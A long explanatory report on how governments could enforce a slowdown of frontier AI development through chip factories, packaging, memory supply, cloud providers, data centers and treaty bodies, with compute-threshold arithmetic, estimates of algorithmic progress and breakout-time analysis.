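# Enforcing an AI slowdown: chip factories, cloud providers, data centers, developers and treaty bodies

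## What is to be enforced, and the points where it can be

An AI slowdown is a deliberate limit on the development of the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from a cap on the size of the largest training runs to a halt that could last decades. They would mainly restrict frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Supporters fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, or that states could go to war over who builds it first. Any such limit needs an enforcer that can detect a violation and stop it. This may be a national regulator, a group of allied governments or a treaty body.

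A slowdown became an active political question in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

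An enforcement chokepoint is a step in AI development that few parties control, so a government can impose a rule there that reaches everyone who depends on it. Income tax works in a similar way when employers withhold it from wages, because there are fewer employers than workers and the wages pass through them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, use the tax comparison to distinguish enforcement in advance from enforcement after the fact. A chip that will not run without a valid licence prevents the violation, as withholding does, while seizing illegal chips is like collecting back taxes.

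The strength of a slowdown rule depends on the chokepoint where it is enforced, because the wording does little by itself. Suppose a law bans training runs above a certain size and relies on companies to report their own. A company that wants to cheat can file a false number or rent computers in a country that has no such law. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the second workaround as a problem even for schemes that trace hardware. The law has force against such a company only if the company needs something that the enforcer, or a cooperating government, can withhold.

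### From the lithography machine to the finished model

The supply chain for an AI model starts with the machines that make its chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. It sells them to chip factories, called fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

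TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and AMD and Google are among the few other designers. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked to feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three companies that make HBM at scale. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging of comparable scale or yield. China's domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips, so these companies do not control all production.

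From the packaging plant, the chips go to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which mount them in machines, often eight to a machine, and sell the servers directly or through distributors. Data center operators install the servers and supply power and cooling. A site with 10,000 chips of the H100 class, a common Nvidia model, draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with at least that much power capacity, including those that do no AI work.

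Developers can train large models without buying chips, by renting computing power over the internet from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. This makes the providers intermediaries, much like banks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use this role by having providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules.

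The developer is next in the chain. It supplies the training method and the data and runs the computation. Few companies work at the frontier, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The developer controls who may use the model as long as it keeps this file secure. If it publishes the file or a thief copies it, there is no longer a small number of parties through which to control the model's use.

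Enforcement gets more precise but more laborious further along this chain. ASML is a single company, so it is easy to find and regulate, but it can't know which models a chip will train, and the same production processes also make smartphone chips. Limiting its sales also doesn't affect chips that customers already own. An inspector in a data center can examine the computation itself, but there are hundreds of data centers to visit, and the inspector has to know where they are.

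### What the rules count

Training creates or improves a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs get better. Inference runs a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Most slowdown proposals concentrate on training. Scher and colleagues explain that the enforcer needs to watch only training if AI development stops before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If such a model already exists and can do harm just by running, the enforcer must also control inference, which requires more invasive checks.

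The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. FLOP/s is the number of operations hardware performs per second. An H100-equivalent is an amount of AI hardware with the same performance as one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues set this at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, a thousand such chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days, and ten thousand perform the same number in three days. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule bans, licenses or monitors a training run. Some proposals also set a limit in FLOP/s, which restricts the size of the computer but not how long it runs.

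Counting computation requires conventions, and a careless one leaves a loophole. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer could switch formats and claim to have done less computation. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The conventions also have to define where a training run begins, because developers often train an existing model further or train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, a plan described below, add the base model's computation to a fine-tuned model's total, and the larger model's computation to a distilled model's total. Otherwise a developer could reach a forbidden result in steps that are each small enough to be legal.

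### Why enforcement centers on hardware

AI development needs computing power ("compute" in the trade), data and algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for compute on four properties:

- It is necessary. The computation that goes into training frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, since large-scale training takes big clusters of machines, usually in data centers.
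- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, and a government can keep it from a buyer.
- It is countable, in operations per second, in memory or in the number of connected devices.

The Board adds that supply is concentrated, so a checking system needs the consent of only a few companies.

Data and algorithms lack most of these properties. Anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost and send it abroad in seconds, and the same is true of model weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cites Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released openly with safeguards. A version without them had leaked before the release. In any case, a user with full access to the weights can train the safeguards away.

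By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already been trained with more computation than the MIRI draft would allow for new ones, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models. They would instead limit further training of these models, because large modifications again require a lot of hardware, which inspectors can find.

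Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to manage because a manufacturer can build controls into them. Phones already block unapproved operating systems and can lock themselves when stolen. An AI chip could similarly report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working when its licence expires. The comparison has limits, though. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who also favor hardware controls, point out that factories make millions of AI chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have many ordinary civilian uses.

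Sources disagree about how well today's chips can do this job. Aguirre says they already contain what a first version needs. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site, or the chips switched off, until better mechanisms exist, because they expect that owners could get around the current ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware checks can be made strong enough for use between states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. This disagreement explains much of the difference between the designs below, because an enforcer who doesn't trust the chips must send people to the site instead of enforcing limits remotely.

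A more basic objection is that compute measures danger only indirectly. Aguirre grants that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit permits stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues respond by restricting some AI research as well, a step they call "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider necessary. That part of their treaty has to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because hardware controls cannot restrict ideas. The four properties are therefore a strong reason to begin with hardware, but a much weaker reason to control only hardware.

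### Three tasks for the enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide the work of controlling it according to where a chip currently is.

Every new AI chip that could contribute to a violation has to go from the factory into a monitored facility. Production monitoring, export controls and chip registries are meant to ensure this.

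**Finding hidden chips**
Many chips were in use before any agreement existed. Owners will declare most of them when their country joins, and the enforcer has to find the rest through satellite images, electricity records or informants.

A monitored chip in a declared data center can still run a forbidden training job. Inspectors, measuring devices, on-chip controls and prior approval of training runs are meant to prevent that.

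The tasks depend on one another. The search for hidden chips can be limited to the start of the agreement if no new chips escape control, but otherwise it has to continue indefinitely.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should still search for old chips, even though production grows so fast that new chips will soon far outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. A hidden cluster big enough for a forbidden run remains dangerous even if someone builds a larger, monitored one elsewhere. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

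For two of the tasks, the enforcer has a crude last resort. It can halt chip production, because there are so few plants, and it can cut the power to a monitored data center. It has no similar option for hidden chips, because it has to find a site before it can shut it down. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as violations require less hardware, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other two tasks do.

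Their division covers only technical feasibility and only specialised AI chips, not gaming cards or ordinary processors. It leaves open how rival governments would check each other's domestic enforcement and what should happen to violators once they are discovered. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that such gaps matter because people ignore rules that nobody enforces, and unverified enforcement invites covert evasion.

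### Where four designs apply their rules

Four detailed designs for a slowdown or halt combine the chokepoints differently. All four cap the computation used in a training run, but their caps differ by up to a thousandfold.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would gather every sizeable cluster of AI chips into declared facilities under a joint technical body. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures strong enough to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for twenty years, and international institutions to keep the arrangement stable. Under its plan, the authorities could call on a cloud provider or a developer to shut a model down in an emergency.

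Aguirre's plan works mainly through chipmakers. A remote "governor" would receive usage data from large clusters and regularly grant or refuse them permission to continue computing. Strict legal liability would deter developers from building the most dangerous systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine limits inside the chip with tracking of chips and customers and legal controls on production and export. Several of their mechanisms come from earlier MIRI work.

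Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in all four designs. Two of the entries they left blank should be filled, because Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a registry that records where chips are, and the appendixes to Aguirre's plan include export controls against countries that stay outside the agreement. A dash marks a point for which a design has no separate measure.

| Enforcement point | Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | Al Ramiah and colleagues (Pause Button) |
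|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs and their equipment | Production monitoring, equipment controls, possible output caps | — | Production tracking, duties on chipmakers | Equipment tracking, output quotas |
| Chips on their way to users | Approval of transfers, export controls, register | Location register | Location register, export controls | Chain of custody, register, export controls |
| The chip itself | Remote shutdown, speed and connection limits | Kill switches | Remote "governor", metered licences | Computation caps, offline licences, connection limits |
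| Cloud provider | Possible ban on renting to non-members | Customer checks | — | Customer checks |
| Data center | Consolidation, inspectors, cameras, power measurement | Inspectors | Remote usage data | Inspectors, cameras |
| Developer | Approval of training runs, research limits | Licences, approval of training runs | Registration, licences, liability | — |
| Hidden sites | Satellites, power records, whistleblowers, interviews | Satellites, aircraft, power records | — | — |

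## Work out how much hardware a violation needs

Before an enforcer can decide which chips to track or which buildings to search, it has to know how many chips a forbidden training run takes. That depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips, how long they run, and how much of their speed the developer manages to use (the utilisation):

chips needed = threshold in FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

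An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips lose time waiting for data, so 40 percent utilisation is a reasonable assumption for a large run. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time takes about 290 chips. The table uses about 1 kilowatt per chip and Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen chips.

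| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Power | Cost of chips | Rule that starts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 3 kW | $0.1 million | MIRI draft: monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 29 kW | $0.9 million | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.29 MW | $9 million | MIRI draft: ban on new models |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | $90 million | Pause Button: ban; *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*: licence |
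| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | $900 million | — |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | $9 billion | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*: ban |

The thresholds come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who count the 10²⁵ figure in Al Ramiah and colleagues' Pause Button as a ban. The Pause Button mentions that figure only as an example of an initial ceiling.

Many more organisations could violate a low cap than a high one. A medium-sized company can afford $9 million worth of chips, but very few organisations can spend $9 billion, and a 290-megawatt site is hard to overlook. However, the higher cap allows much more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted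 a margin in case algorithms improved.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit how fast a computer can be, to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) in the first plan and 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000) in the second. In *A Narrow Path*, this limit restricts training more than the training cap does, because the fastest computer it allows would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

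A violator can change some terms of the formula to need fewer chips. Over 1,000 days, 29 chips can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed, and newer chips are faster still, so a given number of H100-equivalents may require far fewer machines.

Scher and colleagues used the same arithmetic to decide how many chips can safely go unmonitored. Their draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the 10²⁴ limit on new models in two years. An owner could therefore pass the monitoring threshold undetected, but training a forbidden new model would be impractical. The 16-chip limit also spares hobbyists, who rarely own that many, and the treaty body could lower it to eight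 if necessary. The limit is less effective against further training of existing models, because the draft bans that above 10²³ FLOP, which 16 chips reach in 73 days.

### Better algorithms shrink the answer

The formula gives the number of chips needed for a fixed number of operations, but a given capability takes fewer and fewer operations to reach as model designs, training methods and data improve. This is usually called algorithmic progress.

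Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year, or 27-fold over three years. A capability that takes 290 H100s today would then take 11, fewer than the 16 the draft leaves unmonitored. To keep the same assurance, the enforcer would have to divide that limit by 27 too, lowering it to less than one chip.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with a separate estimate for running finished models, a gain of 3.2 times a year, and concludes that the two agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

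Work on more recent models tends to find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k log F + b

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give about 6. But k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each. One family alone implies a gain of 4 times a year and another a gain of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

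MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for the least training computation. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

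The next table shows what these rates would do to the MIRI draft, supposing that 10²⁴ FLOP marked the dangerous level today.

| Yearly gain | Who uses it | Total gain after three years | Months until 16 H100s can do the work of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 27× | 32 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 216× | 19 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1,000× | 15 |
| 20× | MIRI (forecast) | 8,000× | 12 |
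| 60× | MIRI (weighted average) | 216,000× | 8 |

The highest rates probably overstate the danger to a slowdown. Developers who are catching up can learn from a stronger model's output, which isn't possible if the forbidden model doesn't exist yet. Benchmarks also exaggerate progress when developers tune their models to do well on them.

Gains may also be smaller on small computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the past gain to two changes that help more as runs get larger: the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. The paper estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the computing needed by a factor of only 20, against the 22,000 that the 2024 paper implies. At 10²³ FLOP, closer to the sizes that a treaty would regulate, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2.23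 times a year from the same results. Slower gains would give an enforcer more time, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and left out improvements in data, so an enforcer would be unwise to plan on less than threefold a year.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than before. This keeps the rule up to date, but the enforcer then has to find ever smaller sites, and at some size the search fails. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

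### What a limit on training FLOP misses

Some public models were already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and a violator who starts from one needs only the compute to improve it. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for such improvements. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability. That rule is closer to the concern, but someone has to judge whether capability increased.

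Reinforcement learning makes such improvements more valuable. In this method, a model produces many attempts at a task, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Developers used it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier between October 2024 and their late-2025 study was a reasoning model. *METR Time Horizons* measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. It argues that reinforcement learning added roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress without faster growth in computing costs. The estimates of algorithmic progress mostly miss this, because companies publish too little about their spending on post-training, the training that follows the initial run.

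More inference can also substitute for more training. A reasoning model does better when it runs for longer, and a cap on training doesn't count that computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training cuts the inference needed by a factor of ten. If the exchange works in reverse, a developer under a cap could make up for a training run that was ten to a hundred times too small by using ten times more computation on each answer. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, they may still need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

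Distillation from a larger "teacher" model can save even more. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training computation. At that ratio, a copy of a 10²⁴ model would take 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about nine H100s for 100 days. *Keep the Future Human* counts the teacher's computation as well, but that convention works only if the enforcer learns where the training data came from, which a count of operations doesn't show.

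### Whether to restrict research as well

These gaps are the main argument for restricting AI research. Scher and colleagues add that progress can come in jumps. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress, and another such jump could come with little warning. Modern AI also needs far more data to learn than a person does, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. A completely different approach might not need large clusters.

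Their draft would therefore restrict research on more capable or cheaper general-purpose AI, on more efficient chips, and on training split across many small sites. Medical AI, robotics for specific tasks and other specialised uses would remain unrestricted. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks governments need some research limits if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

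One objection is that a cap on computation by itself slows algorithmic research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviews past advances, with some small tests, and finds that the largest ones needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the tasks that AI can complete. If this is right, a ban on large runs also prevents the experiments that would undermine the ban. The rapid gains from reinforcement learning and better data count against this view. The evidence supports the claim that a cap slows algorithmic progress, but not that it stops it.

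Others object that secrecy and surveillance would do more harm than the research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends a proposal for a slowdown negotiated between the United States and China. Developers would publish all their training code and algorithms, nobody would monitor researchers, and the enforcer would concentrate on chips. Outside experts could then check safety decisions, and companies would gain less from an innovation that competitors could copy at once. But secret projects could copy it too. The essay roughly estimates that they could use 38 percent of all progress under full publication, compared with 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. It considers this acceptable as long as safety rules keep algorithmic progress slow and secret projects stay small. The plan therefore also depends on slower research, but would achieve it through open regulation rather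 than bans and monitoring.

The same essay warns that the restrictions could also hinder safety research, because researchers need to study systems like the ones that will eventually be dangerous. A long pause before the invention of the transformer would have produced much safety work that no longer applied. The restrictions also might not hold, since researchers can move to another country and states can hide laboratories. Barnett adds that limits on people will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves. Policing such limits falls under the duties placed on developers.

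Whether research limits are needed depends on how long the slowdown is meant to last. Barnett's "few months" fits only the fastest estimates of progress. If progress is threefold a year, the MIRI hardware limits would hold for two to three years without any ban on research, but even at twofold a year they would not last the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

### Breakout time

An enforcer also needs enough time to act on what it finds. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break the rule and achieving the forbidden result. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the former nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb.

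Solving the formula for seconds instead of chips gives part of this time. A government that seized a legal data center with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁷ in about 290 days. The MIRI draft's low cap is useful here because the breach would come well before the danger, if the draft is right about where the danger begins. A real project would also need time for experiments and failed attempts. Better algorithms shorten the computing time by the same factor as they reduce the number of chips.

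Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, which could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because they wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and quick intervention instead. Their draft allows limits on yearly chip production so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

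*AI Breakout Time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes deriving the whole rule from this quantity. Its target is two to three years before anyone could build an AI that improves itself without human help or that enables biological attacks. The estimate could be badly wrong, so the target includes a margin meant to leave institutions at least one year to react. The enforcer could reach the target by limiting either how capable models may be or how many chips one owner may hold, and could tighten both limits if a better algorithm leaked.

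The essay estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so meeting its target would require reversing some progress. It suggests destroying the weights of some of the newest models, including GPT-6. This is difficult because, as Barnett's paper shows, ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and no known method can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Public models also limit how far back a rule can push anyone, and the essay estimates that the best of them are only six to eight months behind the leading private ones. An enforcer that wants a longer breakout time will therefore have to rely mostly on hardware limits.

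## Limit new chips at the factory

Governments could restrict AI hardware most thoroughly at the factory, because every new chip has to pass through one of a few plants before anyone can hide it. They could halt production of AI chips or cap it at a set number of H100-equivalents a year. They could also let production continue but count every chip, so that inspectors know how many to expect in declared data centers. Finally, they could require manufacturers to build in limits on what a chip's owner can do with it.

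A halt is the easiest limit to check, because any new AI chip that leaves a plant is a violation, but it is also the most expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year. Caps and counts would disrupt the industry less, but they require inspectors inside the plants. Chips are made on wafers, silicon discs that each hold dozens of chips or more, and some chips on every wafer are defective. An inspector who counts only the good chips has to trust what the company says about the rest, so inspectors have to start by counting wafers and include the scrapped chips.

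### How soon a stop would take effect

The Netherlands could stop sales of EUV machines by refusing ASML export licences. The United States also has influence over these sales. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters, July 2026) reports that Washington has barred China from buying EUV machines. Dutch rules also keep China from buying some of ASML's more advanced DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and print coarser patterns than EUV machines. Chinese fabs still buy many of ASML's other DUV machines, and China accounted for about 16 percent of the company's sales in the first half of 2026, so a complete ban on sales to China would cost ASML a lot of money.

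A sales ban would take years to reduce chip output, because fabs would keep using the machines they have. It would mainly prevent expansion. If ASML also stopped servicing its machines, the installed ones would gradually fail as parts wore out and the fabs used up their spares.

Taiwan could order TSMC to stop making AI processors. TSMC makes a processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI, so deliveries would continue for about that long after the order. Closing the fabs altogether would do far more damage than necessary, because the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025. Much of the rest went into phones and computers.

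Packaging is a better target. The same four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of advanced packaging. Stopping this packaging would hardly affect other products and would end deliveries in about eight weeks. Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. An enforcer could therefore slow the growth in chip production just by preventing TSMC from adding packaging lines. This again requires Taiwan's cooperation, which is awkward for a treaty between the United States and China because Beijing does not recognise Taiwan's government.

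Stopping the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would require cooperation from South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung, and the United States, home of Micron. Micron also has memory plants in Japan and Taiwan. Japan also matters to the fabs because its companies supply much of their equipment and the light-sensitive coatings for wafers. The four big designers bought over 90 percent of HBM by value in 2025, and the memory has to arrive before packaging begins, so a stop would again take effect in about eight weeks.

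Memory makers might lose less from such a stop than their HBM sales suggest. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and DRAM is in very short supply. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, say the shortage could last until 2028 and find that ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins than HBM. The companies could move much of their HBM production back to ordinary DRAM, although a halt in AI chips would also reduce the demand that caused the shortage.

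HBM is easy to store, however, so a buyer who expects a ban can stock up. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built up large reserves of foreign HBM in 2024 and 2025, partly through smuggling. Epoch AI expects these reserves to last until the end of 2026. A stop that should work in eight weeks can therefore take two years if the buyer has prepared for it.

| Point of control | Who must agree | Time until deliveries end | What keeps working |
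|---|---|---|---|
| EUV sales | Netherlands, with US pressure | Years, if at all | All installed machines |
| EUV servicing | Netherlands, with US pressure | Depends on spare parts | Machines that have not yet failed; DUV machines |
| TSMC's fabs | Taiwan | About 16 weeks | Packaging of finished processors |
| HBM | South Korea, United States; Japan and Taiwan for some of Micron's plants | About 8 weeks, or longer with stockpiles | Chips that use ordinary memory |
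| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | About 8 weeks | Almost all chips other than AI chips |

China's own plants could continue in every case.

### The chips that already exist

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Cumulative sales tripled that year, rising by about 13 million. About 16 million of the 20 million were running by the end of the year, since installation takes time.

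Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total to about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Its other figures are roughly consistent with this. It forecasts that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it estimates that Nvidia chips provide a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. If Nvidia's share of new chips is the same, the world would add just under 40 million H100-equivalents that year.

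In 100 days, a stock of 60 million chips could complete about 200,000 simultaneous runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 200 of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in the four designs. Halting production therefore cannot prevent violations unless someone also monitors the existing chips.

But it would prevent a very large increase. The next table starts from 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. For the halts, it adds the chips already in production, estimated from the average production rate for 2026.

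| Policy from January 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 | Stock at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, threefold growth a year | 180 million | 540 million |
| Cap at 13 million a year, as in 2025 | 73 million | 86 million |
| Halt at the fabs | 72 million | 72 million |
| Halt at packaging | 66 million | 66 million |

The first row may be too high, because Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep growing at this pace for long without a dramatic change in the economy. Even so, in the first two years a cap at the 2025 level would achieve most of what a halt would. It would let manufacturers replace broken chips and keep their plants and staff, which could make a cap easier to negotiate.

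Algorithms would keep improving during a halt in chip production. If hardware and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a halt would reduce it to threefold.

A production halt alone might not at first restrain the leading developers, who are the main targets of a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. By renting or buying the rest, they could in theory expand five- to sevenfold without any new chips. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so an expansion of that size would cover more than a year of its usual growth. Prices would rise, making smuggling more profitable.

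A halt would also preserve the current distribution of chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten, also using Epoch's data, attribute 1.12 million of 20.2 million chips to China. Chinese negotiators might well refuse an agreement that made this gap permanent, unless it also restricted how the American companies used their chips.

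A rule requiring built-in controls needs chip production to continue, because it affects only new chips. If the total number of chips tripled each year, those made under the rule would be two-thirds of the total after one year and almost nine-tenths after two. But the 60 million older chips would still exist, and a violator would prefer to use them. Continued production therefore helps only if owners have to give up their old chips or put them under inspection.

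### China's own supply chain

China is the only country that has seriously tried to rebuild this supply chain for itself, so its progress is the best available evidence of how long the chokepoints will last.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines. It prints fine patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process this decade, while TSMC plans to reach 1.4 nanometers by 2029. The bank JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to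 Tom's Hardware.

SMIC could still make tens of millions of AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, made what it called a conservative forecast of 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Memory is the tighter limit. China's main producer, CXMT, used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues expect that to rise to about 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese producer, XMC, can supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips.

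Huawei will nevertheless make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, because it has found ways around the shortage. Epoch AI breaks down the total as follows:

- 750,000 chips of the 950PR type, which probably use a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities
- 430,000 older 910C chips, with foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers
- 240,000 of the 950DT type, with Chinese HBM
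- 80,000 of the 950DT type, with smuggled HBM

The slower memory makes the 950PR much less versatile. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's input, because that stage needs less data from memory for each calculation. The HBM controls have therefore reduced the number of chips suited to training by more than Huawei's total output suggests.

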